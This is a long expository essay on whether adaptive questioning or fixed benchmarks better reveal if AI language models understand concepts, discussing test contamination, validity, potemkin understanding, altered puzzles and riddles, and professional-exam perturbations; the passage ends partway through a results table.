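# Adaptive questioning and fixed test sets as ways to tell whether an AI model understands

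## What is being compared, and what would count as understanding?

Adaptive questioning and fixed test sets are two ways to find out what a person or an AI model knows. In a fixed test, every candidate gets the same questions, all chosen beforehand. In adaptive questioning, an examiner (a person, a program or another AI model) chooses each question based on the answers so far. Universities have long used both, in written and oral exams. AI developers mostly report results on fixed tests, called benchmarks, and people often read a high score as a sign that the model understands the subject. But a candidate can also score highly by memorizing the answers, and the two methods may differ in how well they detect this.

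Suppose a candidate has memorized the answer key to a physics test. One question asks what happens to a ray of light that strikes a flat sheet of glass at an angle. The candidate writes the answer from the key, that the ray comes out parallel to its original path but shifted to one side, and gets full marks. An examiner then asks why the ray comes out parallel, and what would change if the two faces of the glass were at an angle to each other. The key doesn't cover either question, but someone who understands refraction can work out that the second face bends the ray back by as much as the first face bent it, and that this depends on the faces being parallel. Alan Turing remarked in 1950 that oral examiners rely on such questions to find out who has learned a subject by rote.

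In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman*, the physicist Richard Feynman (1997) describes almost exactly this case, which he met while sitting in on an oral entrance examination for an engineering school in Brazil. One student defined diamagnetism perfectly, gave the right answer about light passing through a sheet of material, and calculated how far the ray would shift. Afterwards Feynman asked him for an example of a diamagnetic substance, and he could not give one. Feynman then asked what would happen to the image of an object if he looked at it through a glass book and tilted the book. The student said that the image would turn by twice the angle, which is what happens with a mirror. He had just done the correct calculation for "a material with an index", but he did not realize that glass is such a material.

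That examination was oral, and the student did very well in it. An oral test is not necessarily adaptive, since examiners can read their questions from a list. The "multi-turn" tests that evaluators now give to AI models are not necessarily adaptive either. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), defines these as tests that use successive queries instead of one static prompt, but an evaluator can write all of the queries in advance. Feynman's two questions could also have been printed on a written exam, where the student would presumably have failed them too. Feynman's contribution was his choice of question. He asked about glass because the student had just stated the rule that governs it. It is harder than the story suggests to say how much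 such a choice adds beyond the newness of the question.

### Items, contamination, reliability and validity

An item is a single question or problem together with the rule for scoring the answer, and a fixed test is a set of items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two uses of a test's score. One is to measure benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the items in the test. The other is to estimate generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions from which those items might have come. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but show no significant difference in generalized accuracy, because an estimate of generalized accuracy has to allow for luck in which items the test includes.

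Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. This is a constant risk because developers train language models on much of the public web, where many tests and their answers appear. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from a milder problem they call task contamination, in which the model has seen many examples of the same kind of task but not the test items. They compare a model that has seen three school mathematics word problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second may complete a familiar pattern. The word "contamination" on its own is best kept for leaked items, because people also learn by practising on similar problems.

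In testing, reliability is how consistent a result would be if the test were repeated with other items, with another examiner or on another day. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* describes it as the consistency of measurements when someone repeats the testing procedure. In engineering, the word describes the system itself. A comment that Princeton researchers sent to NIST quotes the agency's definition of reliability as the ability of an item to perform as required without failure, where "item" means the system. A test can therefore be reliable even when the model whose error rate it measures is erratic, and so unreliable in the engineering sense.

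Validity concerns the conclusion that someone draws from a score. Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, uses the definition in the professional standards for testing, which describe validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of the scores for a given use. Bandalos adds that no definition is universally accepted. Under the standards' definition, a score can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Full marks on the physics test are good evidence that the candidate can reproduce the textbook's answers but poor evidence that they understand refraction. The scores may also be highly reliable, since someone who knows the answer key will get full marks every time.

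*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) explains construct validity as whether a test of something abstract, like reasoning or understanding, measures what it is meant to measure. The first step is to define that phenomenon, and many AI benchmarks do this poorly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that, in Bean and colleagues' review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half relied on a contested definition of their target or had no definition at all. Adaptive questioning would not fix this, because an examiner who has no definite idea of what understanding a subject involves has no good basis for choosing the next question.

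### Five ingredients of interactive testing

People who recommend "interactive" testing may mean any of five things, and many tests combine several of them. The examples here continue to use the sheet of glass.

| Ingredient | Example | Must it depend on this candidate's earlier answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh items | A teacher writes new refraction problems the night before the exam | No |
| Matched difficulty | Two right answers in a row bring a harder problem | Yes |
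| Follow-ups on content | "You said that the ray comes out parallel. Why?" | Yes |
| Feedback or hints | "Think about the second face of the glass" | Only if the examiner waits for a mistake |
| Search for failures | After one slip about tilted glass, the examiner tries prisms and lenses | Only if the examiner pursues this candidate's slips; a list of known traps needs no adaptation |

Freshness is the ingredient people most easily confuse with adaptation. An item is fresh if the candidate cannot have seen it before, and keeping the item secret is enough to ensure that. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026) describes a programme in which NIST tests models on datasets that it keeps from their developers, at first in quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. A test that uses hidden data can still be entirely fixed, with the same items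 for every model.

Adaptive systems tend to change several things at once. In *JudgeAgent* (2025), one language model interviews another. The candidate first answers batches of questions from a public benchmark, and its average score on each batch sets the difficulty (easy, medium or hard) of further questions that the interviewer generates. If a model did well on the benchmark and badly in the interview, the cause might be that the later questions were new, harder or well chosen, and the two scores alone would not show which.

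The same difficulty arises with human candidates. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, examined 73 students at New York University, in two cohorts, with a voice system that makes up questions as it goes, first about the student's own project and then about a case from the course. Fortune (2026) reports that the system offers clues when a student stumbles. Ipeirotis and Rizakos built it because many students who had handed in good written analyses could not explain a single decision in them when questioned in class. This supports questioning people about their work, but it gives much less support to adapting the questions during the exam. A fixed list of questions about each project, written before the exam, would also have been new to the student and might have identified the same students. Ipeirotis and Rizakos did not run that comparison,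 and they describe their paper as a field report, not a controlled study.

The best-known form of searching for failures is red-teaming, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes as adversarial probing of AI systems to find vulnerabilities. An examiner who keeps probing until the model fails learns that a weakness exists, but the number of failures found this way doesn't show how often the model would fail on ordinary questions.

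To isolate the effect of adaptation, a study has to keep other factors constant. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) does this in a related field, the prediction of people's choices from interviews. Its 26 participants answered both adaptive follow-ups and a set of four fixed ones, and a language model then predicted their choices from each version of the transcript. The model was right 40.2% of the time with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in favour of the fixed questions to about 4 in favour of the adaptive ones, so the study rules out a large benefit but not a small one. The result doesn't directly apply to tests of understanding, where there are right answers and a candidate may be bluffing, but it is a reason not to assume that tailoring a question makes it more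 informative.

### A working notion of understanding

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, but many connect it with abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics who understand how engines work. They can make sense of unfamiliar engines and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. The philosopher Alison Hills adds that a person can accept a statement of the form "this is so because of that" on someone else's word, with little sense of how the two are connected. So the answer to "why?" can be memorized, and if the textbook gives the reason, asking for it may reveal little. Asking what happens under a changed condition is usually a better test, unless the textbook covers that too.

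Other philosophers, including Kareem Khalifa, deny that these abilities are special, since ordinary knowledge and ordinary scientific testing also draw on abilities. A tester doesn't need to settle that dispute, because Khalifa also accepts that understanding involves abilities, and a tester can observe those.

This suggests a workable behavioural definition: a candidate understands a concept to the extent that it performs correctly across the many different questions and tasks that involve it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses the term "functional understanding" for something very similar, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. The paper distinguishes this from human-like understanding rooted in a body and in experience, which it says language models lack.

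*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise definition of understanding a concept and uses it to explain why short exams work for people. For a concept such as the haiku, let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to it, such as possible definitions and possible poems. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns 1 to each string in X that it treats as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f₀, is correct. Someone fully understands the concept if their f equals f₀ on all of X, but X is far too large for any test to check all of it. However, people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If H is the set of interpretations that people actually have, an examiner needs only a small set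 of questions S such that any f in H that agrees with f₀ on S also agrees with it on the rest of X. The paper calls a minimal set of this kind a keystone.

The guarantee depends on H. A language model may have interpretations that no person has, and one of these might agree with f₀ on every question in S but differ from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to follow it when writing, and then correctly judged that its own words did not rhyme.

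They also measured how common such gaps were, using seven models from 2024 and early 2025 and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an instance of it and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also got a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no classification questions wrong, compared with the half expected from guessing. Much stronger models have since replaced these seven, so the rates don't describe current models. Whatever the rates, a set of questions that is sufficient for people may be insufficient for a candidate that goes wrong in other ways.

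Such a gap is different from memorization, which Nwadike and colleagues define as reproducing a previously seen sequence of text almost exactly and succeeding only when the wording changes little. A candidate who has memorized an item tends to fail when the examiner changes the numbers or turns the question around, whereas one whose generalization is patchy handles such variants well, even ones it has never seen, but fails at some other task that the same concept governs. New questions of the same kind will therefore detect memorization but can miss patchy generalization altogether. Mancoridis and colleagues make the same point about sampling: a model that gets 95% on one random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on the next, but neither score measures how well it does on tasks that the exam does not contain.

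The working notion sets no threshold for how many kinds of task a candidate must master or how many mistakes are too many, so it can show only degrees of understanding. It also implies that human understanding is patchy. People commonly believe that they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but the psychologist Frank Keil found that they are often very wrong. Failing one probe does not show that a person or a model understands nothing.

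Some philosophers would object that no behaviour, however good or varied, is enough to establish understanding. John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program cannot by itself give a computer a mind or any understanding. Ned Block described an imaginary machine that stores a sensible reply for every conversation that could fit into a test of a given length. It would pass an adaptive examination by looking up its answers. The table would be astronomically large, so no real candidate works like this, but the case shows that skilful questioning makes memorization harder but not impossible in principle. The objection applies equally to fixed tests and adaptive questioning, because both observe only what a candidate does. It leaves open which gives better evidence about how a candidate will handle questions it has not yet been asked.

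## Why can a high score on a fixed test come without understanding?

A candidate who doesn't understand a subject can still do well on a fixed test for two reasons. The questions or answers may have leaked, so the candidate only has to recall them. Even without a leak, the test may cover only a few of the tasks the subject involves, and the candidate happens to be good at those. Keeping the test secret prevents only the first problem.

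### Leaked questions and answers

Test items can get into training data when a developer scrapes the web and picks up the test's own files, or blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that repeat its questions. Items can also end up in the example questions and answers used to fine-tune a model, and a developer may add them on purpose to raise a score. Filtering out exact copies still leaves paraphrases and near-duplicates in the data.

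Few outsiders can search a commercial model's training data, so most look for indirect signs that it contains the test questions. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) looked for several such signs for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test with thousands of questions in 57 subjects. They first checked whether the questions were online by running web searches on the openings of nine questions from each subject, 513 in all. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five results and the correct answer appeared there word for word. This flagged 13.8% of the questions, with the highest rate in science and mathematics (18.1%) and the lowest in the humanities (10.3%). The rates for single subjects are much less reliable because each is based on only nine questions. Philosophy had the highest rate, 66.7%,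 with six of its nine questions flagged.

A search engine can't show what data a developer trained a model on. Reddy and Karmakar nevertheless estimate that contamination adds about 4 percentage points to accuracy on MMLU. They get this number by multiplying the reported accuracy by the share of flagged questions and then by a constant, 0.4. They did not compare models' accuracy on flagged and unflagged questions, so they assumed the size of the effect rather than measuring it.

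They then tested whether models depend on the familiar wording. For 100 other MMLU questions in six subjects, GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase and an "indirect" version, which describes the key people or things instead of naming them. Six models from 2024 and 2025 answered all three forms. Their average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. The loss varied a great deal by subject:

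| Subject | Original wording | Indirect wording | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US history | 82% | 80% | 2 |
| Mathematics | 42% | 37% | 5 |
| Biology | 79% | 71% | 8 |
| Computer science | 68% | 54% | 14 |
| Law | 64% | 44% | 20 |
| Moral scenarios | 62% | 42% | 20 |

The overall size of the drop is uncertain. It averages 7.0 points across the models but 11.5 across the subjects, because the two breakdowns give different scores for the original questions (61.5% and 66.0%). The paper does not explain why those scores differ.

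Reddy and Karmakar read the drops as a sign of memorization, which would produce them, but so would other things. An indirect question is harder for anyone, because the test-taker must first work out who or what it is about, and no people took the reworded test for comparison. Bad rewording could also make a question ambiguous. With about 17 questions per subject, a drop of 20 points means only three or four more wrong answers per model on average. The drops also match the web search results less well than Reddy and Karmakar suggest. They link law to the high contamination rate in accounting, and moral scenarios to the high rate in philosophy, but none of the six subjects in the table is among the fifteen in which they found the most contamination.

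The results also varied between models. Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 each lost 14.6 points on the indirect versions, while GPT-4o lost none and scored 9 points higher on its own paraphrases than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Reddy and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual form of memorization, but a fault in how their program read the model's answers would be a simpler explanation.

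For their last check, they had models reconstruct missing text. In one version they hid a wrong answer option, told the model which option was correct, and asked it to write out the hidden one. A model that had never seen the question would have little basis for reproducing the exact words of a wrong answer, yet the models did so 14.2% of the time on average. In another version they hid a word in the question, and the models restored it 47.4% of the time. Counting partial matches on the options as well, Reddy and Karmakar conclude that 72.5% of the questions show signs of memorization. That number is surely too high, because a language model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The exact reconstructions of wrong options are better evidence, although some of these are guessable too, for instance when the options form a pattern. It's fairly clear that these models had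 seen some of MMLU, but much less clear how much that raised their scores.

Brand-new questions can also suffer from something like contamination. In *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026) wrote 779 multiple-choice questions about 61 old films after watching each film in full. They first gave the questions to three leading models with only the film's title and year. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 40.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 38.8%. If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 40% means it knew about a fifth of the answers, since 20% plus a quarter of the remaining 80% is 40%.

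People discuss popular films online, and their discussions contain some of the answers, even though the questions themselves had not leaked. Without the film, models did better on questions about symbolism and the film's representation of social groups, which critics like to write about, than on questions about specific visual details. Bamman and colleagues call this contamination, a looser use of the word than usual. As with ordinary contamination, a model could earn marks for understanding a film it had not watched. They removed 151 questions, which lowered the three models' average without the film to about 25%. Five other models then scored between 20.4% and 26.6% on the remaining 628 questions when given only the question. The best result with the full video and sound was 61.1%, from Gemini 3 Flash, while people who watched the films got 82.0% on a sample of the original questions.

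Checks for leaked test questions do not always find a leak. In *KMMMU*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,466 questions with images from Korean civil-service exams, technical qualifications and academic Olympiads. They ran a prefix-completion test, giving models the beginning of a question and checking whether they continued with the original text. They found no strong sign that models had memorized the questions, and they suggest that digitizing many of them from PDF files, instead of copying them from question-and-answer websites, lowered the risk.

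This is only partly reassuring. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't rule out that models saw the source documents or close copies of them. A model may also remember an answer without being able to recite the question, and the technical-qualification questions did come from the web. In addition, Lee and colleagues started with about 68,000 questions and removed every one that any of four models answered correctly, which would have removed many whose answers those models had memorized. A clean result for the remaining questions is therefore weak evidence about Korean exams in general.

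The Korean study also shows why a drop in accuracy after rewording is hard to interpret. When Lee and colleagues translated 200 questions on specifically Korean matters into English, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 42.5% to 29.0% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 58.0% to 40.0%. They attribute the drop to translation removing the legal and institutional terms on which the answers depend, rather than to the models having memorized the Korean text. Korean law, for example, distinguishes a "small vehicle", defined by engine size, from a "passenger vehicle", defined by the number of seats. One model merged the two into a single English expression while working on a question, and so applied the wrong standard. A tester who attributes a drop to memorization therefore has to show that the new wording keeps everything a knowledgeable candidate would need.

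### Passing without a leak

The other way a score can mislead would remain even if every question were secret. The explanation starts from the account of understanding in Mancoridis and colleagues' paper on potemkin understanding. As before, f is the candidate's interpretation of a concept, f₀ is the correct one, and H is the set of interpretations that people have. S is a keystone, a small set of questions that exposes every wrong interpretation in H.

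When an examiner infers understanding from a good score, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The candidate's interpretation f agrees with f₀ on every question in S.
2. The candidate's f belongs to H.
3. The only member of H that agrees with f₀ on all of S is f₀ itself.
4. So f = f₀, and the candidate understands the concept.

Step 2 is so obvious for a human candidate that nobody states it, but it may be false for a language model. Mancoridis and colleagues show that a keystone is a valid test for models if L, the set of interpretations that language models can have, equals H.

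The condition L = H is stricter than it needs to be. The test would still work if models made mistakes that humans don't, provided that each mistake led to a wrong answer on at least one question in S. This is hard to ensure in practice because, although teachers know H rather well from generations of watching students go wrong, nobody has comparable knowledge of L.

The rhyme-scheme example shows how a model can pass a keystone and still misapply the concept. In an ABAB verse, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explained this correctly. It then had to supply the last word of the third line of an ABAB poem whose other lines end in "out", "frost" and "lost". The missing word had to rhyme with "out", as "about" does, but GPT-4o chose "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

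The table compares these answers with those of two imaginary people who misunderstand the scheme.

| Candidate | Explain ABAB | Complete the poem | Does "out" rhyme with "soft"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who understands ABAB | Right | Right | Right |
| Someone who thinks that neighbouring lines rhyme | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Someone who thinks that only lines 2 and 4 rhyme | Wrong | Wrong, except by luck | Right |
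| GPT-4o | Right | Wrong | Right |

If these were the only human candidates, the request for an explanation would be a keystone by itself, because both of the confused people fail it. GPT-4o explains correctly but then fails the task that a correct explanation was supposed to show it could do. Mancoridis and colleagues consider this combination impossible for a human. That seems too strong for a single case. "Soft" nearly rhymes with "frost" and "lost", so the model may have matched the wrong line, and a person in a hurry could do the same. The argument depends on how often such slips happen.

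To find out, they ran their experiment with seven models and 32 concepts, among them the slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model first defined each concept, and the researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves. The models then had to use the concepts in three kinds of task:

- In classification, a model had to decide whether an example was a true instance of the concept. For the literary concepts, the researchers wrote examples and collected others from poetry competitions held after the models' training had ended. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For psychology, behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
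- In generation, a model had to produce an instance under constraints, for example a game with a certain number of players in which particular players have a strictly dominant strategy.
- In editing, a model had to change or complete something so that it became, or stopped being, an instance. One such task was to fill in the missing part of a haiku.

Leaked answers can't explain failures on these tasks, and the competition poems were new to every model.

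The models defined nearly all the concepts correctly, and for those concepts Mancoridis and colleagues report "potemkin rates" of 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. These numbers are not all on the same scale. A model that flips a coin on a yes-or-no question will be right half the time, so for classification they double the error rate:

potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

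On this scale, 0 means perfect performance and 1 means that the model did no better than chance. A rate of 0.55 therefore corresponds to an error rate of 27.5%, or an accuracy of 72.5%. The rates for generation and editing are plain error rates, which were not doubled because guessing would rarely succeed on those tasks. The version in the conference proceedings gives 0.44 as the overall rate for classification, but the rates it lists for the seven models average 0.55, so 0.44 is probably a mistake.

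The gap varied by model. In generation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the time and Qwen2-VL 62%. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, had the lowest rate in classification (0.47) but tied for the highest in editing (0.52).

### How well does the result stand up?

An accuracy of 72.5% on yes-or-no questions is poor for a model that has just defined the concept, but PPC Land's *AI models fake understanding while failing basic tasks* overstates the problem when it says that models "fail catastrophically" at applying what they know. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a more careful critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers and makes them harder to read. That is a fair complaint about presentation, but the critique wrongly halves all three rates when only the classification rate had been doubled.

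The critique's more serious objection is that people, too, can memorize definitions they can't apply, as Feynman's student in Brazil did with diamagnetism. Mancoridis and colleagues use a definition as the keystone because they hold that anyone who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. If students like Feynman's are common, H contains wrong interpretations that pass the definition question, so a definition is not a keystone for humans either. The experiment would then show that definitions are a bad test for everybody, not that models fail in a peculiarly inhuman way.

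Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. In a further analysis, a model passed the keystone only if it could define the concept and also classify several examples correctly. They then checked whether it could answer ten more questions about using the concept, and found that a longer keystone improved the results only modestly. But answering all ten correctly is a demanding standard. A model that gets each question right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would meet it for only about 60% of concepts.

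Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people, so they did not measure how often people who define a concept correctly go on to misapply it. They only give examples of failures that, in their judgement, no human who understood the concept would make. Experts may also disagree about whether a Reddit post shows a particular bias, so some of the models' "errors" could be reasonable readings. The LessWrong critic guesses that the human rate of misapplication would be below 20 to 30% and accepts the study as at least some evidence that models generalize badly, which seems about right. The study shows that these models often could not use a concept they had just defined, but we can still only guess whether they are much worse than students at this.

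A second experiment in the same paper avoids some of these problems by comparing each model only with itself. Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. On average, models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, or 0.22 when doubled in the same way. GPT-4o did so in 32% of cases, but o3-mini, a later reasoning model from the same company, did so in fewer than 2%, so language models evidently don't have to be this inconsistent.

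They also had each model answer questions from MMLU, write five related questions for every conceptual question it got right, answer those, and grade the answers. In one case, Claude correctly identified second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but rejected that answer when grading it. Across all the models, the grade contradicted the model's own answer about 31% of the time, or 0.62 after doubling. o3-mini did no better than average, with a doubled rate of 0.66. The LessWrong critic found it puzzling that reasoning models were more consistent in one test but no better in the other, and the paper does not resolve this.

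Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the experiment on 2026 models. In related work, *KLEAR* (2026) tested eight models on Korean questions at three levels, each requiring more application of the same underlying knowledge. No model did better at the highest level than at the middle one. For three Korean models, failures to apply knowledge made up 37.3% of errors at the lowest level and 76.9% at the highest. When the researchers supplied the relevant knowledge, seven of the eight models scored at least 83.3% at the middle level, but scores at the highest level still ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. So some models could not reliably use facts they had been given. People would presumably also find the highest level hardest, so the results do not show that this gap between knowing and applying is unique to AI models.

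*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports an error that is closer to being unique to models. The researchers altered correct definitions of technical terms to make them false and asked models to judge them. Every model accepted 69 of the false definitions. Both reasoning models accepted another 78 that at least one simpler model rejected. One of the altered definitions described a standby component that takes over when a failure occurs, but omitted that the failure must be in the primary component. The researchers think the reasoning models knew enough to fill in the missing phrase and so did not notice it was missing. A knowledgeable person can make this mistake too, but a test writer who expects errors to come from ignorance would not think to look for it.

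None of this evidence required a live examiner. Mancoridis and colleagues found the gap between defining and using a concept with tasks they had prepared in advance, and the software study also used prepared definitions. Even in the experiment where models wrote their own questions, each new question depended only on the concept and on whether the previous answer was right, so a tester could have written similar questions beforehand. The gap appeared when the task changed from explaining a concept to using it, and a fixed test can include both kinds of task. The case for live questioning has to rest on something else, perhaps that a concept bears on far more tasks than any fixed test can hold, so someone has to choose which ones to try.

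## Can a fixed test be repaired without an examiner?

A tester who suspects that candidates have memorized the answers can alter the known questions, generate new ones from templates, keep the questions secret or replace them often, or ask several linked questions about each concept. None of these methods requires an examiner. The tester can do all of this before the exam and still give every candidate the same questions, so the test remains fixed.

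### Altering a known question

In a classic puzzle, a snail at the bottom of a 10-metre well climbs 3 metres every day and slips back 2 metres every night. On which day does it get out? The answer is day 8, because the snail is 7 metres up after seven nights and climbs the last 3 metres on the eighth day before it can slip. Dividing the depth of the well by the net gain of 1 metre a day gives the wrong answer, day 10.

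A tester could alter the puzzle in two ways:

- **New numbers.** The well is 14 metres deep, and the snail climbs 4 metres and slips back 2. It now gets out on day 6.
- **A changed condition.** The well is 10 metres deep again and the snail still climbs 3 metres, but it also slips back 3. It never gets out, because every morning it is at the bottom again.

| Original | New numbers | Changed condition | What the pattern suggests |
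|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The candidate works the problem out, or has practised both kinds |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The candidate remembers "day 8" |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The candidate has a method for snail puzzles but doesn't check whether it applies |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The candidate probably made an arithmetic slip |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The candidate was careless, or the original is badly worded |
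| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The candidate can't solve such problems |

One set of three questions proves little, because a slip or a lucky guess can produce any of these patterns. With many pairs of originals and variants, a tester can count. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which the candidate gets the original right and the variant wrong, which *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) calls a flip. Let *c* be the number in which the reverse happens, and *n* the total number of pairs. The drop in accuracy is then

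(b − c) / n

If a model's errors are merely random, *b* and *c* will be about equal, whereas memorization adds only to *b*. If a study starts from questions the model has already answered correctly, *c* has to be zero, and every random error looks like a sign of memorization.

The changed condition also makes the snail puzzle easier, so difficulty can't explain why a candidate solves the original but fails the variant. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made 97 well-known puzzles trivial in this way. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof takes some ingenuity. But if there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each purple one can meet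 a yellow one, which leaves them all maroon.

The models did well on the original puzzles and poorly on the trivial ones, where they often reused steps from the harder solution. To check that the models could handle the easy logic at all, Malek and colleagues moved 64 of the trivial puzzles to a new setting, replacing the chameleons with football fans who switch teams. Every model did better on these than on the trivial puzzles in their familiar wording, which is good evidence that memory of the originals was hurting performance.

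Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found much the same with 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants. Eleven models were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the variants. The researchers reworded a puzzle whenever a model gave an unintended but logically valid answer, so even careful writers of altered questions evidently write some ambiguous ones.

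### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to riddles and tested people on the same questions. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one of the originals, the solver has to explain how a cowboy can ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. The usual answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is the next day.

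Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, in separate conversations and without extended reasoning, and gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer. Another model scored the answers and accepted any that were logically valid. Its scores agreed closely with those of a person who checked 240 of the answers. On paper, 100 adults each answered six questions, three of each type.

The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while people averaged 50.5% and 80.5%. Overall, the models scored 67.9% and people 65.8%, so a single total would have made them look alike. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. People's errors on genuine riddles were more mixed, with 57.6% coming from taking the riddle literally.

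Fascendini and colleagues also ran a prefix-completion test, like the one in the Korean exam study, giving models the first 40% of the words of each genuine riddle. The table shows how often a model's continuation was nearly identical to the original.

| Model | Riddles completed almost word for word | Accuracy on genuine riddles | Accuracy on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
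| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

Across nine models, the rank correlation between word-for-word completion and accuracy on genuine riddles is .88, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the models identically. On its own this is modest evidence, because the sample is small and a stronger model might both remember more text and solve more riddles. A finer analysis adjusted for overall differences between models and between riddles. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of answering the altered version correctly were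 0.76 times as high. Memorized answers would explain why recall helps with the original riddle and hurts with the altered one, but general ability would not.

Still, a model that has memorized a riddle can answer the altered version correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 completed the same number of riddles almost word for word, yet Gemini got 86.0% of the altered ones right and Claude 34.6%. The altered questions separated the two models, which a check for memorized text would not have done.

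The comparison with people is not quite even, because each person answered several questions in one sitting and could notice that some had no trick, while the models saw every question in isolation. Some of the altered riddles are also odd things to ask, such as what you call a fly with wings, and a sensible person might suspect a trick. Fascendini and colleagues answer that a model that expects a trick because riddles usually have one is still relying on the question's form rather than its content. This seems right for the cowboy riddle, but less so for questions that nobody would ask sincerely. The study also can't show how well the models would do with extended reasoning.

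### Altered questions in a professional exam

In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, Ul Haq and Cabot (2026) got milder results when they altered questions from sample exams for software testers. They first tested 60 models on 30 of these exams, with 1,171 questions in all. The exams and their answers are online, so models may have seen them in training. Only two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reached the 65% pass mark in every exam.

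Ul Haq and Cabot then took one question that the model had answered correctly at each difficulty level of each exam, and altered it in six ways. A certified tester checked that the meaning had not changed. This produced 515 altered questions per model, or about 86 for each kind of change. GPT-5 got 93.6% of its altered questions right and Gemini got 91.5%.

| Change | Errors by GPT-5 | Errors by Gemini 3 Flash |
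|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 3 | 8 |
| One neutral sentence added | 4 | 7 |
| Several neutral sentences added | 5 | 8 |
| Answer options reordered | 4 | 5 |
| Irrelevant options added | 5 | 7 |
| All options replaced by irrelevant ones, with "none of the above" added | 12 | 8 |

(Gemini's errors add up to 43, although its total score implies 44.)

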